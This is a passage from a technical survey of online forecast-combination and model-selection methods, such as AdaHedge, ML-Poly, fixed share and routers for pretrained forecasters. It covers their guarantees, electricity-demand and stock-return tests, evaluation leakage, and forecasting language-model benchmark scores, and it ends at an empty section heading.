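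This holds because the minimum weight gives the model that will do best in an interval at least α/N when the interval begins, so the earlier proof works from that date with α/N as the starting weight. But the best share and learning rate depend on the length of the interval. With ten models, the general bound on regret over any 100 periods is 20M if the settings are tuned for 100 periods, but 116M if they are tuned for 10,000. The second bound is useless because regret over 100 periods cannot exceed 100M.

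Strongly adaptive algorithms have a good regret bound on intervals of all lengths at once. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) builds one by running several copies of fixed share, tuned to T periods, T/2, T/4 and so on, and combining their forecasts with another algorithm. For 1,024 periods, eleven copies cover every length down to a single period. The regret on each interval is roughly that of a copy tuned to its length, plus the regret added by combining the copies. Like the adaptive window of Han and colleagues, this method doesn't require choosing a time scale in advance, and it doesn't need a change detector.

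### Algorithms that set their own learning rate

The best learning rate depends on T and M, which the forecaster may not know, and it protects against a worst case that seldom occurs. AdaHedge instead sets the rate from the losses so far. In each period, it computes the "mix loss", −(1/η) ln(weighted average of exp(−ηℓ)), and subtracts it from the weighted average of the losses. The difference is the part of the regret that the second term of the bound covers. AdaHedge adds up these differences and uses ln N divided by their sum as the next learning rate. A period with a large difference therefore lowers the rate, while one in which the models have similar losses hardly changes it. Ballarin and colleagues report that the regret is at most twice the sum of these differences.

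For A and B, AdaHedge's learning rate is 0.69 in month 2 and falls to 0.44 by month 13. The sum is then 1.57, so the regret is at most 3.1. But the weight on B for month 13 is 0.39, almost the same as with a fixed rate of 0.5. AdaHedge chooses the rate automatically, but its regret is still measured against the best single model over the whole past.

ML-Poly, which Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven introduced in 2014, has a different weight formula. After each outcome y, a model with forecast f receives a credit of

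2(ŷ − y)(ŷ − f),

where ŷ is the ensemble's forecast. In the simplest version, the next weights are proportional to each model's total credit if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the ensemble forecasts 105 and the outcome is 108. A model that forecast 100 gets a credit of −30, and one that forecast 110 gets +30. A third model that forecast 130 gets +150, although its own squared error is 484, because more weight on it would have moved the ensemble in the right direction.

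This credit comes from the gradient of the ensemble's loss with respect to the weights. Using gradients instead of the models' own losses gives a guarantee relative to the best fixed weighted average, which can be much more accurate than the best single model. Exponential weighting and fixed share also have gradient versions.

Bernstein online aggregation combines slopes with exponential weights and gives each model its own learning rate, which falls as the model's squared regrets accumulate. Ziel (2021) notes in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* that the algorithm's guarantees are nearly the best possible against both the best single model and the best fixed average.

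### Forecasting electricity demand

Electricity companies have used these algorithms more than most other forecasters. They forecast every day, learn the outcomes quickly and often have many models. Devaine and colleagues tested the algorithms on two datasets. The Slovak dataset covered demand from 11:00 to 12:00 on 1,095 days. It had 35 models, and the researchers didn't know how they were built. The French dataset had 24 models and covered every half-hour of 320 days from September 2007 to August 2008.

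Some models were specialists that forecast only in certain conditions, such as winter. The algorithms set an inactive model's weight to zero and share the total among the others, and the best single model is judged only on the periods when it was active. The table shows root mean squared errors, with the algorithms' settings chosen in hindsight:

| Method | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
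| Equal weights | 31.1 | 0.72 |
| Best single model in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.78 |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.68 |
| Exponential weighting, models' own losses | 30.5 | 0.72 |
| Exponential weighting, slopes | 28.2 | 0.63 |
| Fixed share | 27.0 | About 0.60 |

On the Slovak data, adding the share to exponential weighting lowered the error from 30.5 to 27.0, while using slopes lowered it only to 28.2. Using both gave an error of 27.2, so slopes did not improve on the share alone there. Even without the share, the slope version beat the best fixed weights on both datasets, which is possible because its weights can change over time.

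Choosing the settings in hindsight makes the algorithms look more accurate than they would be in real use. Devaine and colleagues therefore repeated the test, at each date using the settings that would have given the lowest total loss up to then. Fixed share's error on the Slovak data rose from 27.0 to 27.8, still well below that of equal weights. This tuning method has no theoretical guarantee, but the learning rates that do have one performed poorly. On the Slovak data, the theoretical rate for the slope version was about 5,000 times smaller than the best one, so the forecasts were almost the same as with equal weights.

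The lockdowns of 2020 were a harder test. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, applied ML-Poly to half-hourly French demand. Their standard model, which adds up smooth effects of temperature, the calendar and recent demand, was trained on data up to August 2019. The pool also contained versions that adapted to new data, one that used the changes already seen in Italy, and one that treated every day as a Saturday. The table shows root mean squared errors in MW:

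| Forecast | 1 Sept. to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Best single model in each period | 979 | 1,902 | 854 |
| Saturday model | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| ML-Poly without the Saturday model | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
| ML-Poly with the Saturday model | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

In the first month of lockdown, the Saturday model was the least accurate in the pool, but adding it reduced the ensemble's error by 19%. The other models forecast too much demand and the Saturday model too little, so ML-Poly immediately gave it a large weight. A rule that selects models by their individual losses would not have selected it.

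However, the researchers added the Saturday model and several others designed for the lockdown on 16 March, with equal starting weights, so the algorithm didn't have to detect the break by itself. They also made the task easier by using actual temperatures instead of forecasts. They give no results for keeping the weights equal, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from adapting the weights and how much from having a diverse pool.

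In a forecasting competition in early 2021, teams submitted forecasts of a city's hourly electricity demand each day for 30 days, so they could not benefit from hindsight. According to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021), two of the top three teams used online aggregation. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) reports that a variant of the winning entry, which combined 28 models with ML-Poly, had a mean absolute error of 10.9 MW, compared with 11.2 MW for the best single model. Within two of the four model families, though, ML-Poly was slightly worse than the best member.

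Ziel came third with Bernstein online aggregation, though the top three entries did not differ significantly. To illustrate the method for one day, Ziel chose five models from a larger pool, some trained on about three years of data and some on a few months. Their combined error was about 10% lower than the best single model's over a 60-day validation period. That figure is probably too favourable, because Ziel chose the five models using their performance on the same 60 days.

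### Newer applications

The combination puzzle still appears in recent work. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) forecasts French demand a day ahead with three versions of one model, each using a different weather forecast. In 2023, Bernstein online aggregation had an error of 1,090 MW, compared with 1,097 MW for equal weights and 1,112 MW for the best single version. In 2024, the errors were 958, 957 and 1,000 MW. With only three similar forecasts, most of the gain came from averaging, and adaptive weights had little room to improve on it.

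The opposite happened in a large, uneven pool. Ballarin and colleagues forecast US economic growth over 48 quarters with pools of 1,000 partly random neural networks. In one pool, where about a fifth of the networks always forecast close to zero, AdaHedge's mean squared error was 42% lower than the equal-weight average's, and follow-the-leader did slightly better than AdaHedge. In another pool, AdaHedge beat the average by 21%, but follow-the-leader's error was 22% higher than the average's. AdaHedge was therefore the safer choice, though 48 quarters is a short test.

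Forecasters can also apply these algorithms to prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome a given share of the time. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) tests this on the electricity demand of 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China, measured every 15 minutes. With all four forecasting models, aggregation gave narrower intervals than an existing method, Conformal PID, and the intervals still contained close to the intended 90% of outcomes. Results against two other adaptive methods were mixed.

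### Limits of the guarantees

Low regret means doing well compared with the models in the pool, so it is little help when they all fail in the same way. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the ensemble's forecast lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in the pool, so it will be too high whenever every model forecasts too much demand.

Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, measured how much this matters. They trained seven models of daily French demand on data from 2012 to 2018, then combined their forecasts with ML-Poly from January 2019 to January 2021. In a second version, they added 16 corrected forecasts to the pool. Each came from a regression of demand on the seven forecasts and a constant, with a different rate of discounting for old data. These regressions can correct a bias that all seven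 models share. The table shows root mean squared errors in MW:

| Forecast | Before lockdown | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| ML-Poly, seven models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| ML-Poly, seven models and 16 corrections | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

The same algorithm's error during lockdown fell by more than half once the pool contained suitable forecasts. When the lockdown began, the algorithm gave more weight to the regressions with short memories, without any information about the date. But on two other datasets, where the models' errors were highly correlated, the corrections improved accuracy by less than 0.5%.

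A regret bound also applies to a total, so it doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be good. The squared-error bound of 4.6M for ten models allows four of the worst possible forecasts, which could come at any time. Han and colleagues point out that prediction with expert advice is designed to do well in the long run, whereas their adaptive window is designed to choose a good model for one particular date. Their guarantee requires assumptions about the data that regret bounds don't.

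Delayed outcomes weaken the bounds. Ballarin and colleagues prove theirs for forecasts one period ahead and note that longer horizons need a separate analysis. A simple way to forecast h periods ahead is to run h copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that the outcome of each copy's last forecast is known before it forecasts again. The copies' regrets add up, so the squared-error bound is h times as large. For ten models and forecasts 12 months ahead, the bound is 55M, or 55 times the largest possible loss in one month.

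A short delay may do little harm in practice. For the French data, Devaine and colleagues followed the electricity company's rule that all forecasts for the next 24 hours must be ready at noon. The algorithm could update its weights only once every 48 half-hours, so they were up to 47 losses out of date. The researchers show that a regret bound still holds under this rule, and the errors in the table for France already include the effect of the delay.

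## Choosing among neural and pretrained forecasting models

Most of the rules so far choose a model by applying a fixed formula to past losses, such as averaging them over the last 12 months. When the candidates are neural networks, researchers often train another model to choose among them. A trained selector can respond to current conditions before new errors arrive. But it has to learn from the same noisy losses, and the past it learned from may not resemble the present.

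### Predicting errors and learning weights

Arbitration trains one extra model per candidate to predict that candidate's loss from the current inputs. In *Drift-Adjusted And Arbitrated Ensemble Framework For Time Series Forecasting* (2020), the forecaster keeps a committee of candidates that did well recently and weights them with a softmax. This is exponential weighting with a learning rate of 1 and the predicted next loss in place of the cumulative past loss. If the predicted losses for next month are 4 for candidate A and 2 for candidate B, B's weight is 0.88, even if A has the lower cumulative past loss.

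Giacomini and White's regression predicts the gap between two losses, whereas arbitration predicts each loss separately. With linear regressions on the same inputs and dates, subtracting one predicted loss from the other gives the same result as predicting the gap directly. With more flexible models, the results generally differ, and the models that predict each loss may mostly learn when all the candidates fail together, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Arbitration also works poorly when recent data differ from the data used to train the error-predicting models. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) found a similar weakness in a model that predicts large errors so that the forecaster can reject risky forecasts. The model's scores ranked forecast origins by their actual errors, but less accurately when the researchers applied it unchanged to a new domain.

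A gate computes the ensemble weights directly from the current inputs, without predicting errors first. Training adjusts the gate to reduce the error of the combined forecast. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) describes a version that learns from many series at once which weights give low errors for series with particular features, such as a strong trend. For a new series, the forecaster computes its features, gets the weights from the gate and uses them to average the forecasts.

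*OneNet* (2023) is an online forecasting method that combines two neural network branches, one for patterns over time and one for relations between variables. It learns the weights on their forecasts and adjusts them as data arrive, whereas most earlier online neural methods only updated the parameters of a single model. Later work found a fault in how researchers had tested OneNet and similar methods.

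### Outcomes used too early

The fault affects tests of forecasts that cover many periods at once. For example, a 60-period forecast made after period 100 covers periods 101 to 160, so its full loss is unknown until period 160. In the faulty tests, the model updated on all 60 outcomes after only one period, then forecast periods 102 to 161. It had already trained on 59 of those 60 values. The problem doesn't occur with a horizon of one period, because the outcome arrives before the next forecast.

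*The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) reports that OneNet, FSNet (an earlier online network) and several newer methods used future outcomes to some extent. It removed this leak before comparing them with its own method, which had the lowest error on every dataset.

*Continuous Evolution Pool* also corrects the timing, by making a new forecast only once all the outcomes of the last one are known. It compared four methods (OneNet, FSNet and two that retrain on stored examples) against the plain temporal convolutional network they were all built on, at horizons of 30 and 60 periods. Across eight datasets, the four methods beat the plain network in only five of 32 comparisons. OneNet was better on two datasets and worse on six, and its error on exchange rates was about twice the plain network's.

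These results rank the methods with correct timing but don't measure how much of their earlier success came from the leak. Early outcomes can't fully explain OneNet's poor results, because it was also worse than the plain network on all eight datasets at a horizon of one. The comparison also put OneNet at a disadvantage because each dataset contained a single variable, so its branch for relations between variables had no relations to model.

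It is not difficult to use only errors that are already known when a decision is made. For example, Kwak and colleagues forecast 96 periods ahead, and their retraining trigger uses only errors from forecasts whose 96 periods have all passed.

### Perfect foresight and constant switching

A pretrained forecasting model, or time series foundation model, learns from many series and can then forecast new ones without further fitting. Many such models are available, and none is best in every case. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, call the component that assigns weights to them a router. A router can learn the weights from validation data, estimate them from past performance, base them on similarity to earlier cases, or set them by rules about properties such as the sampling frequency.

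In *SYNAPSE*, Das, Goyal and colleagues (2025) motivated their router with a selector that has perfect foresight. At every forecast step, it picks whichever of six pretrained models is closest to the actual outcome. It changed models at 14% to 58% of steps, depending on the type of data and the horizon, and had a much lower error than any single model. Das and colleagues took this as proof that choosing one model is not enough.

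But the selector would also switch constantly if there were nothing to learn. Suppose N models are equally good, and their errors are independent of each other and over time. Each model then has a 1/N chance of being best at the next step, so the selector switches with probability 1 − 1/N, or 83% with six models. With six models and normally distributed errors, the selector's mean absolute error is 77% lower than any single model's, even though no rule that has to choose a model in advance could beat a random choice.

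The observed rates are below 83%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a good model stays good for a while. Part of the gap could arise because some models win more often than others. Errors within one forecast also tend to persist. If demand stays above all six forecasts for ten hours, the highest forecast is best for all ten hours and the selector never switches. A forecaster can't use this run, because all the forecasts are made from one origin, before any of those ten outcomes is known.

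In *The Complexity Router*, Soni, Guduguntla and Das (2026) found that choosing the better of two pretrained models for each series after seeing the outcomes lowered the average error on daily M4 competition series from 1.206 to 1.065. (Errors in the rest of this section are relative to those of a simple seasonal forecast unless stated otherwise.) This 12% improvement is an upper limit on what a router can achieve, because running both models in advance doesn't show which one to use.

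### How Synapse sets its weights

Synapse, the router that Das and colleagues built, starts with each model's forecast distribution for every step of the horizon and a rolling window of recent performance. It then works through the horizon one step at a time:

1. Give each model a weight inversely proportional to its average loss in the window. The loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a whole forecast distribution is from the outcome.
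2. Draw about 1,500 random values from the models' distributions, in proportion to the weights, and pool them to form the combined forecast.
3. Treat the median of the combined forecast as if it were the actual outcome, and compute every model's loss against it.
4. Add these losses to the window, drop the oldest ones and move to the next step.

The third step is needed because the outcomes are still unknown, but it adds no information from outside the forecasts. If five models forecast 100 and one forecasts 120, the median will be near 100. The sixth model then loses weight, even if the outcome turns out to be 120. Das and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call it confirmation bias.

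They tested Synapse on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon:

| Method | Relative error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the six models, equal weights | 0.762 | 0.517 |
| Pooled samples, equal weights | 0.738 | 0.507 |
| Best single model (Moirai2) | 0.728 | 0.516 |
| Synapse | 0.719 | 0.496 |

Synapse's relative error was 1.2% lower than Moirai2's and 2.6% lower than when it pooled samples with equal weights. Its advantage over single models was largest at long horizons. At short horizons, its relative error was slightly higher than Moirai2's (0.700 compared with 0.695). Much of the gain from changing the weights came from data on web traffic and cloud computing, where the error fell from 0.737 to 0.690. The error fell by less than 3% in five of the other six domains and rose slightly in the sixth.

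The comparison with equal weights tests two changes together. Synapse sets its initial weights from real past errors, then adjusts them using simulated outcomes. A version that kept the initial weights for the whole horizon would show whether the simulated outcomes help, but Das and colleagues' ablation doesn't include one.

In 23.5% of steps, Synapse gave its highest weight to the model that turned out best, compared with 16.7% for a random choice among the six models. That is better than chance, but it doesn't show that Synapse can detect when to switch models, because always picking the model that is most often best would also beat 16.7% unless all six were best equally often.

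### Keeping models for conditions that return

A network that keeps updating can lose what it learned about winter during the summer. The Continuous Evolution Pool stores separate copies for different conditions. It begins with one network, trained on the first quarter of the data, and labels it with the mean and standard deviation of its inputs. For each new forecast, it then does the following:

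1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the latest inputs, and find the stored network with the closest label.
2. If the new mean is more than three standard deviations from that network's usual mean, copy the network and give the copy a new label.
3. Forecast with the chosen network or the new copy.
4. When the outcomes arrive, train only the network that made the forecast. Skip this update if the outcomes themselves appear to come from new conditions.
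5. Delete networks that have been idle for too long relative to how often they were used.

The pool can switch as soon as the inputs change, without waiting for forecast errors. However, it can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the level of the series stays the same.

*Continuous Evolution Pool* tested the method with seven types of network on eight datasets. It lowered the mean squared error in 47 of the 56 cases, by 3.5% on average. The next table compares retrieving the nearest network with a softmax gate, which combines several networks and trains all of them. Each figure is the mean squared error averaged over the seven types of network and two horizons. The first column is calculated from the separate results for single networks:

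| Dataset | Single network | Nearest retrieval | Softmax gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.304 |
| Transformer 1, hourly | 0.350 | 0.336 | 0.359 |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 2.711 | 2.584 | 2.749 |
| Transformer 1, 15-minute | 0.809 | 0.751 | 0.819 |
| Transformer 2, 15-minute | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| Exchange rates | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.417 |
| Road traffic | 0.604 | 0.606 | 0.557 |
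| Weather | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.346 |

Retrieval was better than the gate on five of the eight datasets, and on those five the gate was also slightly worse than a single network. The paper attributes the gate's weaker results to its softmax, which gives every network some weight, so data from current conditions gradually overwrite what the other networks learned about earlier conditions. The gate did best on the other three datasets. The pool rarely created new networks there, so the comparison was largely between one network and an average of several, and averaging helped.

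The pool also did well against pretrained models, but nearly all of its advantage came from training on the local series. With SegRNN, one of the seven types of network, the pool beat Chronos 2, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5 on six of the eight datasets, and SegRNN without the pool beat them on the same six.

The paper sketches a proof that the pool's regret grows only as √(KT), for K recurring conditions and T steps. The sketch assumes that the pool almost always identifies the current condition correctly. If the pool chose the wrong network in a fixed share of steps, even 1%, the resulting regret could grow in proportion to T and eventually make up most of the total.

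### When recalling beats relearning

A stored model is useful only if relearning the old conditions would be slow. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for classification. It uses a pretrained classifier that learns from labelled examples supplied with each query, without changing its parameters, so recalling an old condition means supplying its stored examples again. In this setup, labels arrive one batch late.

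Suppose a condition returns for J batches of B examples each. Let a* be the accuracy with the stored examples and a(n) the accuracy after n new ones. Ignoring the first batch, before any new labels have arrived, the average gain from recall is

(1/J) Σ max(0, a* − a(jB)), summed over j = 1 to J − 1.

For example, suppose a condition lasts five batches and the stored examples give 95% accuracy. If relearning gives 60%, 75%, 85% and 90% in batches two to five, recall adds (35 + 20 + 10 + 5)/5, or 14 percentage points on average. If relearning reaches 95% after one batch, recall adds nothing. The formula applies only if the stored examples come from a single condition and recent losses clearly show which set of examples is best.

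In controlled tests, the classifier relearned some conditions from 50 examples but needed more than 1,000 for others. Wu and colleagues' method weights stored and recent examples by their loss on the last labelled batch. On these data it was 86.4% accurate, compared with 84.1% for discarding old examples after each detected change. When Wu and colleagues shifted the change-points by 200 examples, so that stored segments mixed two conditions, the method went from 3.1 points better than discarding to 3.7 points worse. Detecting the changes, instead of cutting segments at fixed intervals, restored the gain.

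Gains were much smaller on 29 real streams, where the method averaged 83.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% when using only the latest 1,000 examples. A simple window of 3,000 examples was more accurate than a version of the method with fixed segments on 21 of the 29 streams, and needed about 2.5 times less computation. The method had the higher average only because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes.

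Wu and colleagues also limit the harm from recalling the wrong examples. They mix the resulting prediction with one based on recent examples alone, using a second, slower set of weights that depends on a discounted record of both predictions' losses. With fixed segments, this reduced the largest shortfall against using recent examples alone on any real stream from 2.3 points to 0.25.

### Choosing by features of the series

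A forecaster with thousands of series can also use each one's features to choose its model, without waiting for forecast errors. Soni and colleagues tested this on 4,227 daily M4 series, choosing between a pretrained model and a linear one that takes little compute. They measured four features of each series: how regular its cycles are, how variable it is, how closely it repeats from week to week, and how strong its trend is. They set thresholds using 40% of the series, then used the pretrained model for a new series if at least one feature passed its threshold.

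| Choice on the other 60% of series | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Always the linear model | 1.233 |
| Random choice, same share to each model as the rule | 1.225 |
| Always the pretrained model | 1.206 |
| Four-feature rule | 1.179 |
| Perfect foresight, same shares | 1.072 |

The rule beat always using the pretrained model in all 100 random splits of the series, although it chose that model for only about a third of the series. It achieved 30% of the possible gain over a random choice. One feature, weekly repetition, did almost as well alone. Soni and colleagues made only one forecast per series, so the study shows that features help match models to series, but it doesn't test whether they help decide when to switch models within a series.

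Features helped less in a test on unfamiliar datasets. In *BEYOND STATIC LEADERBOARDS*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used results from other datasets to recommend three models for series with a given feature, such as intermittent events. The three included the best model in 138 of 211 cases when chosen by overall accuracy, 140 when chosen by accuracy on series with that feature, and 145 when chosen by how well their forecasts responded to artificial changes in the feature. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements modest and conclude that one feature or one measure is not enough for a reliable choice.

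Features can also guide the choice of settings for a classical model. *MetaARIMA* (2026) learns from many series which settings suit which features for ARIMA, a standard family of models based on past values and errors. It was more accurate than the pretrained models Moirai2 and TimesFM, and competitive with Chronos-2. More diverse shortlists of settings worked better, probably because similar settings tend to make the same errors.

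*TimeRouter* (Ning, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines features of the series, each model's error on the latest part of the series, and the forecasts themselves to choose among four pretrained models. For each model, a classifier estimates how likely that model is to be the best. The router uses the top model only if its score is clearly ahead and the forecasts differ enough for the choice to matter. Otherwise, it averages the four forecasts with inverse-error weights.

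On GIFT-Eval, TimeRouter had a relative error of 0.6765, 3% lower than Chronos-2, the best single model (0.6978). Synapse's leaderboard entry, at 0.6986, was slightly worse than Chronos-2 alone. The option to average reduced TimeRouter's error by 0.009 at long horizons but raised it by 0.0014 at short ones. With Chronos-2 removed from its pool, leaving three weaker models, TimeRouter had an error of 0.6876, still lower than Chronos-2's.

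The 3% is hard to interpret for two reasons. Ning and colleagues' ablations don't include a version that always averages the four forecasts, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from routing rather than averaging. The router also learned from about 155,000 examples in the benchmark's own training data, so a forecaster with an unfamiliar kind of series may gain less.

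## Tests of rolling selection against cross-validation

Rolling selection and one-off cross-validation differ in how often the forecaster chooses a model and which past errors determine the choice. Either can change without the other, since a forecaster could rerun cross-validation every month or choose once using each model's latest 12 forecast errors. Much of the evidence comes from studies that repeat the choice in every method and vary only which errors are used, so it shows the value of recent errors better than the value of choosing repeatedly.

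### What a fair test needs

To measure what repeated choice adds, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Give both procedures the same candidate pool, and refit the candidates on the same schedule. Otherwise, a gain from fresher parameters can look like a gain from reselection.
2. Settle the length of the selection window and all other settings before the test period begins.
3. At the start of the test period, choose one model by cross-validation and keep it.
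4. At every origin, apply the rolling rule again, using only errors known by then.
5. Forecast the same dates with the equal-weight average and with each candidate alone.
6. Compute the loss gap between the procedures on each date, and test whether chance could explain it.

On the second step, *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that accuracy usually differs little between tuning and new data when there are few settings to try and no major structural change in the data. Forecasters who consider rolling selection expect such changes, so the precaution matters more for them. The researcher should freeze the selection rule, such as "lowest average loss over 12 months", rather than the model it picks.

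The fifth step guards against weak comparators. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) covers forecasts for individual buyers on a marketplace, where the operator can rank the methods for each buyer by their errors at earlier origins. The possible gain is the gap between a simple baseline and a selector with perfect foresight. Always using DeepAR, a neural network trained on many series, closed 52% of that gap, and the best method that could forecast for every buyer closed 54%. A rule that chooses separately for each buyer is worth running only if it closes more of the gap than that. It also needs earlier errors to rank the methods, and requiring just three earlier origins excluded about half of the 11,516 combinations of buyer and origin.

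For the last step, *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) presents the two standard tests as regressions on the loss gap. The Diebold–Mariano test fits only a constant:

gapₜ = μ + noise.

If μ is zero, the two procedures are equally accurate on average. The Giacomini–White test adds information known at the origin, such as the previous gap:

gapₜ = a + b gapₜ₋₁ + noise.

Here the null hypothesis is that a and b are both zero, so nobody could have predicted which procedure would do better. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) gives a general form of the test, in which the researcher multiplies each gap by q variables known in advance and averages the products. If the null hypothesis is true, a statistic based on these averages approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The test remains valid when the outcomes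 contain measurement error that averages zero, but more accurate measurements make a real difference easier to detect.

Models A and B from the first section show how the tests can disagree. Their twelve loss gaps average −0.08, with a standard error of 0.60 if the gaps are independent, so the Diebold–Mariano test finds no difference. With a constant and the previous gap as the two variables, the Giacomini–White statistic is 7.0, above the 5% threshold of 6.0. The fitted regression predicts a gap of 2.8 for month 13, which favours B. Eleven pairs of months are far too few for the chi-squared approximation, but the example shows why switching between models could help even when their average accuracy is equal. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* reports that the Giacomini–White approach can give badly wrong false-alarm rates as a test of equal average accuracy,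 so a result just past the threshold is weak evidence.

Two selection rules are especially hard to tell apart because only the months in which they pick different models provide evidence. Suppose they disagree in 20% of months, and in those months the average gap in accuracy is a quarter of the gap's standard deviation. The average gap then reaches two standard errors after about 64 disagreements, which takes about 320 months. Few economic datasets are that long, so a study that finds no significant difference may have been too short to detect one.

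### Industry stock returns

Capponi and colleagues tested ATOMS, which picks a separate selection window for each pair of models, on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios. The August 2026 version of their study covers forecasts from January 1990 to November 2016. The candidates were random forests and three kinds of linear model, with several settings and training windows ranging from one month to the whole history. Each month, every selection method picked one candidate for each industry.

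They measured accuracy by R², which here is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared returns. A forecast of zero every day therefore has an R² of zero. The table gives averages over the 17 industries. The regime-switching model in the last row is a linear model with two sets of coefficients, one for each of two hidden market states:

| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
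|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window (ATOMS) | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, last 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

ATOMS had the highest R² in every column. But the cross-validation in this table was also rolling, because Capponi and colleagues reran it every month on the latest 36 months. They didn't test choosing a model once in 1990 and keeping it, so the results can't show how much a forecaster would have lost by doing so.

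Choosing models by their results over the last 32 months, the naive way of adapting, gave about half the R² of choosing by all history, and less than cross-validation on a window of similar length. Noise is a likely reason, because the researchers held out only 20% of trading days for comparing the models, or about 130 days in 32 months, while five-fold cross-validation tests each model on all of the roughly 750 days in its window. A different fixed window was best in each recession, so no single one was a safe choice.

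The first recession lasted only five months in this test, although it looks like the clearest case for using recent data. The data begin in September 1987, so only 33 to 37 months of history were available, and the 32-month window left out at most five of them. From July 1990, the omitted months included October 1987, when the stock market crashed. The short window may therefore have done better because it excluded that one extraordinary month, not because it responded faster to the oil shock of August 1990.

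The errors on the held-out days also differ from the forecast errors that an ordinary rolling rule uses. Capponi and colleagues picked the held-out days from the same months as the training data, so a candidate model could train on the days just before and after a held-out day. The final comparison is fair because they chose each month's model using only earlier months, but it doesn't test a rule that averages errors from actual past forecasts.

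An R² of 0.049 is 14% higher than one of 0.043, but the corresponding squared error is only about 0.6% lower, and about 1.5% lower than with monthly cross-validation. Small improvements can still be valuable to an investor. In portfolios that weighted industries by their forecast returns and risks, the monthly Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) was 0.33 with ATOMS and 0.30 with either all history or cross-validation. In simpler portfolios that used only the sign of each forecast, the ratio was 0.36 with ATOMS and 0.35 with each of the other four selection rules, including the 32-month window. The main results don't include an equal-weight average of the candidates' forecasts or a statistical test of the differences in loss, so it is unclear whether averaging would have done as well and how much of the small advantage is luck.

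### Language-model scores as time series

Someone choosing a language model for next year's work from scores on past questions faces the same choice. People usually average each model's scores over all the questions, whatever their dates. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, instead treated each model's scores as a time series. They tested 19 models (13 open models, six of them also in a version that reasons before answering) on 12 datasets of dated material, such as patents, court decisions and medical papers. For each year or month, they predicted every model's score from its scores on earlier material.

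Using the latest score instead of the historical mean reduced the average error from 3.1 to 2.0 percentage points for yearly predictions and from 2.2 to 1.7 for monthly ones. The pretrained forecaster Chronos-2 lowered these errors further, to 1.9 and 1.3.

The researchers then repeatedly took a shortlist from the 19 models and picked the one with the highest predicted score. They counted a choice as poor if the chosen model scored more than two points below the best on the shortlist. For yearly choices, methods that took account of dates led to roughly half as many poor choices as the historical mean. For monthly choices, Chronos-2 still did better than the historical mean, but the latest score did worse, even though it had predicted the scores more accurately.

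Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting each prediction error into the average error over all 19 models and the remainder. The shared part can't affect the ranking, just as a common shock cancels when a forecaster subtracts one model's loss from another's. If next month's questions are harder and every score falls by ten points, the historical mean will be ten points too high for all the models but can still rank them correctly. The table shows how much each method reduced the error compared with the historical mean:

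| Method | Total error | Error after removing the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Latest score, yearly | 35.1% | 25.5% |
| Chronos-2, yearly | 37.1% | 23.0% |
| Latest score, monthly | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Chronos-2, monthly | 38.2% | 23.3% |

Most of the latest monthly score's advantage was in the shared part. A single month's score is also noisy. Several of the datasets have 10,000 questions a year, or about 830 a month. For a model that answers 70% correctly, the standard error is about 0.5 points for a yearly score and 1.6 for a monthly one. A margin of two points separates acceptable choices from poor ones, so the noise in a monthly score can easily change which model is selected.

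Pooling did worst on a task of sorting scientific papers by subject. The historical mean picked Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 target years, although the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them. The researchers updated the mean every year, but old scores still dominated it, so it hardly changed and repeating the selection made no difference.

The dates in this study are those of the questions, most of which are older than the models, so some models may have seen the "future" questions in training. Thomas and colleagues addressed this on a separate coding benchmark by using only months after each model's training data ended. Using the latest score as the prediction still gave a 39% lower error than using the historical mean. This check did not cover the choice of model.

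### Recent data or all past data in macroeconomics

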